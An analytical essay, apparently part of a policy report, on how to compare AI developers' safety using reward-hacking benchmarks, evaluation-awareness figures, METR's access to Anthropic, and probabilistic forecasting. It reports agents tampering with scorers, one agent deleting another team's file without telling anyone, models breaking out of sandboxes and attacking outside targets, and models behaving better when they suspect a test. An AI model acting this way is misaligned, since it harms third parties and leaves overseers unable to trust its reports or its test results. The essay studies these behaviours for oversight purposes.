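The best public comparison of late 2026 is probably Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 safety benchmarks that the security startup launched in December. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), testers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared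 cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan had results for 20 models, and those below include the highest and lowest. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
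|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were Nvidia's, and the two lowest places went to closed American models.

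This is a much better measure than the Navy's ship count, because an outside body gave every model the same tasks and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. But an assessor would still have to decide which model represents a company. Google DeepMind would look respectable judged by Gemini 4 Neon but very poor judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Small differences also mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could therefore come mostly from one scenario or from a slight tendency to cheat in all of them. An official would want to know which, because a company can probably fix a problem in one scenario more easily than a general tendency.

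The British government has its own figures. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs of the hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If the runs were independent, chance could move a rate of 12% by about three points either way, so the differences between the three OpenAI models are too small to rank them.

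OpenAI may well have made progress on cheating, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% does not show a sixteenfold reduction, because the two figures measure different things. UK AISI tested agents that search for a hidden piece of data under explicit rules, while Gray Swan mostly gave agents ordinary office and software chores.

CyberScoop reports that UK AISI found no relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and that the institute's researchers suspect training methods explain the differences in cheating rates. If they are right, these rates are useful evidence about a developer's safety posture, because they reflect how the developer chooses to train its models.

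It is less certain that petty cheating predicts worse behavior. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that it does. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Tests on single agents may also understate the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating score for a single agent might therefore have been weak evidence about how the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face together would behave.

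### Models that recognise the test

Anthropic's sandbox results are harder to interpret. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see whether its models would reach outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The last two rates are practically equal, and both are far below 39%.

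The fall could reflect better training, but it could also reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than the company's other recent models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Two measurements of how common this awareness is differ widely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's measurement. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits, and a judge scored how clearly awareness of a test had shaped something the model did. Such awareness had shaped the model's behaviour in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that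 a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Assume the worst, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and misbehaves at a rate *r* in the others, then

observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*.

For Mythos 5.2 the observed rate is 3.1%. If *a* is 43%, *r* is about 5%, which is still far better than Mythos 5, but if *a* is 96%, *r* is about 78%, which could be worse. Neither result is an estimate of how the model really behaves, because the awareness figures come from different tests, and a model can suspect a test without acting any differently. But awareness would have to suppress misbehaviour in about 92% of runs to explain the whole improvement, and some published awareness figures are below that and others above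 it.

Safety comparisons lack a figure for how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being evaluated. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card hardly addresses the direction or size of this effect. Anthropic and UK AISI, which have the best access, both studied Mythos 5's attack on the open-source maintainer and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

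Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to count it even if a developer argues that the model thought everything was simulated. In replications of the incident, Mythos 5 often justified its belief in a simulation with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies and recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

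Grok 4.7's 50.9% is more informative than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, because a model has little incentive to look worse in a test than it is.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

An outsider can learn more if a company opens its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. It assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. This speedup matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find a flaw in one model before the next arrives.

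METR had extensive access to Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training data and computing figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

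METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

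METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A net assessor would need to know which explanation is true, since the answer affects any comparison between Anthropic and its rivals.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but this was the least certain part of its analysis. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for the cause.

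The access seems to have improved the answer. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models make it much harder to believe that the pace was steady apart from one jump at Mythos, which is how it could look from released models alone. Well-informed people without the data had also underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

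But readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and list in general terms what was missing. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report might not be sure what it showed.

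A government can also be denied access to the redacted material. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, the company's head for the UK and Ireland replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

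The investigation also let METR check Anthropic's public statements against its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The published sentence was correct on that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

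METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR had now criticised the reasoning in two Anthropic reports. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions.

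Marshall would have found this useful in the same way as the Air Force's record of underestimating its costs. An assessor who knows that a company's estimates tend to be low can correct for it. But nobody has done an equivalent study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Z.ai, whose reports may be better or much worse. If an assessor marked Anthropic down for what METR found, the other companies would learn to refuse METR access.

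### Promises and records

Stated policies are the easiest evidence to compare, because an assessor can put the documents side by side. Much of the AI Safety Index compares companies this way. But two companies could adopt the same threshold and apply it differently, as the argument over "a factor of 2" shows. Comparing countries is harder still, because American companies commit to frameworks they write themselves, while Chinese companies largely follow their government's rules.

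Models' behaviour in use would be the best evidence if anyone could count incidents properly. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts and rates 121 of them as severe. An AI classifier labelled the reports, and nobody verified them. No one knows how often people used each agent without trouble, so a popular and fairly safe product could easily collect more complaints than an obscure dangerous one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more careful, but 18 of its cases come from METR's own evaluations, so they aren't really a record of use.

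Even a company's own records depend on how hard it looks for incidents, so a rival that reports none may not have looked. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search afterward found nothing else as serious.

The rate of bad runs also depends on which models are counted together. UK AISI's 10 bad runs out of 122 come to 8%. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 9 of 43, or 21%, for Mythos 5 alone. The other models together apparently had one bad run in 79.

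Records of use are least comparable between the United States and China. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, other people run it on their own machines, so the developer has no transcripts of those runs. Records may also get worse everywhere. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

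### Are rough measures good enough?

A net assessor would reply that Marshall's measures were rough as well. An analyst can see a large difference or a long trend without an exact count, provided he is honest about the numbers' flaws. NIST acknowledged such limits when it described its counts of cheating in past evaluations as detections by its current tool rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

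That reply holds for much of the evidence here. No plausible fault in Gray Swan's test would overturn the finding that Grok 4.7 cheats often. METR's alternative estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide a range for predicting next year's models, but all of them are above 1. An official could reasonably conclude that the company had sped up and that its safety staff had less time per model.

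Some errors also cancel out when models are compared. If a tester misses a third of each model's cheating, the ranking and the trend are still correct.

Evaluation awareness doesn't cancel out in comparisons between models, because it differs from one model to another and seems to be rising. In Anthropic's figures, the model with the lowest rate of sandbox-breaking was also the one whose awareness most often affected its choices. If the Soviet Union had improved its camouflage every year while American satellites counted fewer tanks, neither acknowledging the problem nor collecting more of the same data would have told an analyst whether the Soviet army was shrinking.

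Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Chinese models are getting better at recognising tests, so a Chinese developer's scores could improve for a year without any change in how its models behave in use. American scores could do the same, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which country had made real progress. Capability is also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so an assessor can't easily use it to correct the safety figures.

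A government could therefore most usefully ask developers to measure how differently each model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic did something close to this when it reran its break-ins with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 did badly. If several developers let the same outside team test their models this way every year, an assessor could start to tell whether a model behaves better or is just better at guessing when a situation is real. Without these tests, an assessor can be fairly confident that Grok 4.7 cheats too much, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra is as honest as it looks.

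## Should alignment risk be stated as a probability?

An assessor who is "fairly confident" that a model cheats too much might be 70% sure or 95% sure, and a reader can't tell which. Net assessors have usually been content with this vagueness, but many people who study forecasting think it lets assessors avoid ever being proved wrong.

The two camps are arguing about slightly different things. "A model will escape its developer's control in 2029" is a point forecast. A probability, such as "a 5% chance by the end of 2029", is also a number, but it allows for other outcomes. Some good reasons to avoid point forecasts therefore don't apply to probabilities.

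### Marshall's reasons for avoiding forecasts

From 1953 a subcommittee attached to the National Security Council estimated how much damage the United States and the Soviet Union could do to each other in a nuclear war five years ahead. Marshall said in 2015 that this gave "a kind of score", but he wanted to know more about the rivalry than "just the outcome and some arbitrary date" (*Conversation with Andrew Marshall*, transcript, Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2019). For example, the Soviet army had to teach many of its conscripts to drive, and it bought two sets of equipment for its tanks so that one would still work. An analyst who only forecast the winner of a war would have had little reason to find this out.

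Rivals also react to what they expect. Suppose an American office forecasts that Chinese developers will catch up in 18 months. Washington responds by tightening its chip controls, and the Chinese developers take three years. The forecast then looks foolish, although it may have been reasonable when the office made it.

A single number also hides the reasons for it. Two officials might both put the chance of a serious loss of control at 5% but want to spend money on different things, because one worries about companies using untested models internally and the other about openly released Chinese models. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change that probability. They also warn against planning around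 one comfortable future that seems probable. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

These are good reasons for not relying on a number alone, but weaker reasons for leaving it out. Marshall made forecasts himself, in words. In The American Interest's *The Exit Interview* (2015), he said he looked back twenty years to make projections five to ten years ahead. He also recalled trying to persuade a senior Pentagon official in 1987–88 that the Russians were "really finished". He deserves credit, since the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. But the warning, as he recalled it, had no date, so he could have claimed the same credit if the country had lasted until 2005. His estimate that the Soviet military took 10 to 20 percent of output is much easier to check, because he gave a range that others could compare with later figures.

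### Keeping score

Government officials have understood phrases like "serious risk" in very different ways. In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

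Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades persuading experts to give numbers he can score. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.9 scores 0.01 and one who gave it 0.6 scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster gets a much larger penalty. Someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time.

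The rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and states *p*, her expected score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*². This score is lowest, and therefore best, when she states 0.7, which gives 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25.

One score means very little, since a person who says 60% should be wrong four times in ten. Scores over many questions begin to show whose judgment to trust. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency ran large forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about world politics. The most accurate 2% of forecasters became known as superforecasters, and they stayed accurate in later years, which luck would not explain. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides, reports that they beat CIA analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified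 information.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 forecasts to test whether exact numbers carry more information than words. The forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the broad categories that intelligence analysts express in words, so at least some of the extra precision carried information.

However, most of these questions were about events months away. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell as events became more distant. Alignment risk involves both near and distant events, so Tetlock's evidence supports stating probabilities for only some of the judgments an assessor would want to make.

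### How have forecasts about AI done?

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that works with Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part had reason to argue persuasively as well as to forecast accurately. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a gap that months of argument did little to close.

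By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. On four questions about AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Both groups had expected too much of clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all subjects, the typical forecaster did no better than simply extending the existing trend.

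Those forecasts are dated, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Two later projects are more informative about current forecasting. The AI Digest, a newsletter, asked 421 of its followers to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored their predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025.

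| Question | Year of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025? | 2022 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 | 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | 2024–25 | 62% | 82% |
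| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | 2025 | 60% | Yes, November 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95. Tossing a coin would have been much better.

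The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and until recently only one had been solved. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The experts' 60% earns a respectable score of 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect how far off their timing was. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed them in August and September 2025, when most of them would presumably have given a tiny chance of this happening within 15 months. A quarter of them gave it less than a 30% chance even by 2040.

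AI progress in 2026 nearly overtook another forecast while experts were still making it. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts to forecast this measure in a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, and that model alone achieved most of the progress the experts had expected for the whole year.

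People who expected faster progress have had to revise too. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than he and his colleagues expected. He cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's measure from 5.5 months to 4. An official who had planned around a single date would have had to rewrite the plan every few months.

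Most of the large errors were forecasts of slower progress than actually occurred, though the AI Digest's forecasters expected too much progress on one coding test and too much public worry about AI. An assessor should therefore probably treat an expert panel's median date as later than the true one, at least until the panel's record improves.

The panel's results also show how an exact number can mislead. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030. Someone who thought a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" whatever happened should have answered 25%, even if she considered rapid progress very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, as readers noted in comments under its *Introducing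 LEAP*.

### Why catastrophe is hard to score

Nobody has a track record of forecasting alignment catastrophes, because none has ever happened. People often state their estimate as "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it and that people mean different things by "doom". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly says that any such figure should at least come with a defined event, a time span, the conditions in which people use the AI, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure.

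In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-term scores and their views of long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle whose view of those risks to believe.

Waiting to see what happens won't settle which probability is right either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people were split into two groups. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the sceptics will have the better Brier score, almost zero against 0.04 (lower is better). But even if the true risk were 20%, humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving. Survival would therefore favour the sceptics' forecast by 0.9988 to 0.8, or about 1.25 to 1, which is very weak evidence after more than seventy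 years.

Averaging the two groups' estimates is no better, because neither group believes the result. The ordinary average is about 10%, and the geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%.

A forecast of catastrophe may also change what people do. If a government office announces a 20% risk and developers respond by containing their models properly, the catastrophe may never happen and the forecast will look like a false alarm. Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that chipmakers came to treat as a schedule they had to keep.

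One remedy is to forecast what would happen under a stated condition. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a small trial in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of hypothetical advances in AI's ability to do AI research. Conditional forecasts make the reasoning clearer, but nobody can score them if the condition never occurs. A warning in words has the same problem. If the Pentagon had acted on ONA's early warnings about China and deterred a crisis, critics could have called the warnings alarmist.

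A more basic difficulty is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a simple insurance model in which the total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of catastrophes by then and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An insurer can estimate both for hurricanes from past storms. An analyst of AI can't estimate *Z* without first imagining what the catastrophe would be.

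Carpenter and colleagues therefore want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday, with the wind speed given. Keeping the two jobs separate seems wise, because someone who spends weeks describing a disaster vividly may come to think it likely. Team B might have done less harm if someone else had estimated how likely its account of Soviet aims was to be true.

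### Scenarios with questions attached

Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021) proposes using scenarios and probabilities together, because each makes up for what the other lacks. Scenarios, they write, often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasting gives too narrow a view (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020).

In practice, an office would write a few scenarios that differ in important ways, then work backwards from each to the events that would probably precede it. It would turn those events into questions with deadlines, and forecasters would give each question a probability and update it as news arrived. A single question might resolve oddly for reasons nobody foresaw, so the office would need several questions for each scenario.

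The questions have to pass what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future should be able to answer them without asking what they mean. The slides on strategic foresight give "Will I fall in love?" as a question that fails and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" as one that passes. "Will AI become dangerously misaligned?" also fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as "dangerously misaligned".

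They should also be questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The worried and sceptical groups in the institute's collaboration searched together for events by 2030 that would most change their views of the risk by 2100. Disagreement about how likely these events are is useful, since an event that both groups expect equally won't show which of them is right.

### An example for 2027

An office might compare two scenarios. In one, oversight keeps up, with developers finding and fixing alignment problems about as fast as their models improve. In the other, oversight falls behind, and models become more capable faster than anyone learns to control them. The office might then choose four events to watch for by December 31, 2027. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

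| Event by the end of 2027 | If oversight keeps up | If oversight falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider discovers that a frontier developer's agent has broken into a real organisation before the developer does | 20% | 60% |
| An evaluator with inside access estimates that a developer is improving its models at least three times as fast as in 2024–25 | 30% | 60% |
| Three developers, at least one of them Chinese, let the same outside team test how their models behave when a situation seems real | 30% | 10% |
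| CAISI judges an openly released Chinese model to be less than four months behind the best American ones | 40% | 50% |

Suppose the office starts by thinking the two scenarios equally likely. The first event is three times as likely if oversight is falling behind, so if it happens, the odds of that scenario go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The second event is twice as likely in that scenario, so if it happens too, the odds become 6:1, or about 86%. That figure is somewhat too high because the two events are partly the same evidence, since a developer that is speeding up is also more likely to miss a break-in.

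The third event alone would instead cut the chance that oversight is falling behind from 50% to 25%. The fourth alone would raise it only to 56%, so the Chinese gap is a poor guide to which scenario is approaching, though an official might still want to follow it for other reasons.

The office can learn from the forecasts before any break-in occurs. If the forecasters also think the two scenarios equally likely, they should give the first event a 40% chance, halfway between 20% and 60%. If their forecast rises to 50% by the summer, that implies a 75% chance of oversight falling behind. At the end of the year, the office can score the forecasters on all four questions and give more weight to the more accurate ones next time.

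The questions still need careful drafting. Someone independent has to decide who discovered a break-in first, and some break-ins may never become public. Companies can also drop a measure that a question depends on. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas during 2025. Forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy, which covers models resisting shutdown and improving themselves, and OpenAI did raise it. Nobody could score the question on persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped the category.

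Sarma and colleagues advise against making each event trigger a policy automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They do want governments to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their assumptions. For the first event in the table, that might mean reopening the assessment within a month and leaving the policy decision to officials.

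The office could still ask its staff for a probability of catastrophe, with the event, date and assumptions written down. It should report the full range of answers and the reasons for them, not the average. If the estimates ran from 0.12% to 20%, an official would still not know the risk, but could ask the people at each end what they expected to see next year that those at the other end did not.

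## Does the method still work when the danger comes from one's own systems?

Suppose a net assessment found, on excellent evidence, that American developers were twice as careful as Chinese ones. An official who read it would know who was ahead but might not know how worried to be, because both could still be careless. In a military balance, being ahead is most of what matters, because the danger comes from the other side's forces. But a misaligned model can harm the company that built it, that company's rivals, or somebody else. When OpenAI's agents got loose during an evaluation in July 2026, they attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in it.

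### Relative and absolute safety

Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and the two chances are independent. If the chances are *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

which here is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The table shows what happens as the developers become more or less careful.

| First developer's risk | Second developer's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
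|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 8% | 20% | 26.4% |

If the first developer halves its risk, it becomes twice as safe as its rival, but the total risk only falls to 14.5%. Even if it eliminates its own risk, the total is still 10%. In the last row, both developers are more careless than in the second, and the total danger has nearly doubled. Yet the first developer's lead has grown, because its rival is now two and a half times as risky instead of twice. An assessment that reported only relative positions would count this change as a gain for the first developer.

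The numbers also affect where a government should spend its effort. Starting from the second row, cutting the careless developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.95 points, and cutting the careful developer's risk by the same amount lowers it by 0.9. A government that cared only about the total would therefore value a safety improvement in either country about equally. Marshall, by contrast, would probably not have advised the Pentagon to help the Soviets maintain their forces.

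The developers' risks are probably not independent, because they use similar training methods and some train their models on other companies' outputs. In the extreme case, two developers with a 10% risk each would always fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one disaster would then fall from 19% to 10%, but the chance of both failing would rise from 1% to 10%. Neither could then help contain the other's accident. An assessor who compares both countries' models is well placed to find out how many flaws they share.

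### One's own weaknesses

A defender of net assessment can point out that it always covered one's own side. The practice is older than ONA. In 1953 a temporary subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated how badly the Soviet Union could hurt the United States by mid-1955. Its report, *Summary Evaluation of the Net Capability of the USSR*, estimated that American air defences would shoot down only about 7% of attacking bombers before they reached their targets. The radar network had gaps and could hardly detect aircraft flying below 5,000 feet. The subcommittee expected this share to rise to 27% by 1955, with low-flying aircraft still a problem.

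But a gap in the radar network was dangerous only because the Soviet Union had bombers, whereas OpenAI's slowness to notice its agents' attack would have been dangerous even if no other country had an AI industry. Collecting unflattering facts about one's own side is therefore still useful, but a rival's strength no longer determines how good one's precautions have to be. An assessor would need a standard that applies to each developer on its own, such as whether it would notice a break-in by its own agents within a day.

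### Capabilities against safety work

A more promising approach is to treat the competition as one between how fast AI capabilities grow and how fast people learn to control them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a version of this comparison in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that governance is falling behind because AI is progressing faster than work on safety standards, on verifying that companies meet them, and on giving companies reasons to take part.

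Brundage also suggests a way to check whether companies are cutting corners. In 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. If they had become more efficient at testing, they should also have been fixing a larger share of known or easily found problems before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems. Two examples can't establish a trend, but an assessor with access to the companies' records could calculate the share of such problems fixed before release for every model since.

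Some invented figures show why the two speeds matter. Suppose each new model brings ten serious flaws, and a company's safety team can fix two a month. If a new model arrives every six months, the team can fix twelve flaws and keeps up. If one arrives every three months, the team can fix only six, leaving four unfixed per model, or sixteen a year. The team is working as carefully as before, and a comparison with a rival that had also sped up would show no change.

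METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so this worry is not just hypothetical. But AI could also speed up the safety team. If it doubled the team's speed to four flaws a month, the team would again keep up. An assessor would therefore want to know which kind of work AI speeds up more.

Marshall would have recognised some of the differences between capabilities work and safety work. Better capabilities bring in customers and show up in benchmark scores, while the main result of good safety work is that accidents don't happen. A company will therefore tend to favour capabilities even if nobody there decides to neglect safety, and this asymmetry could last for years.

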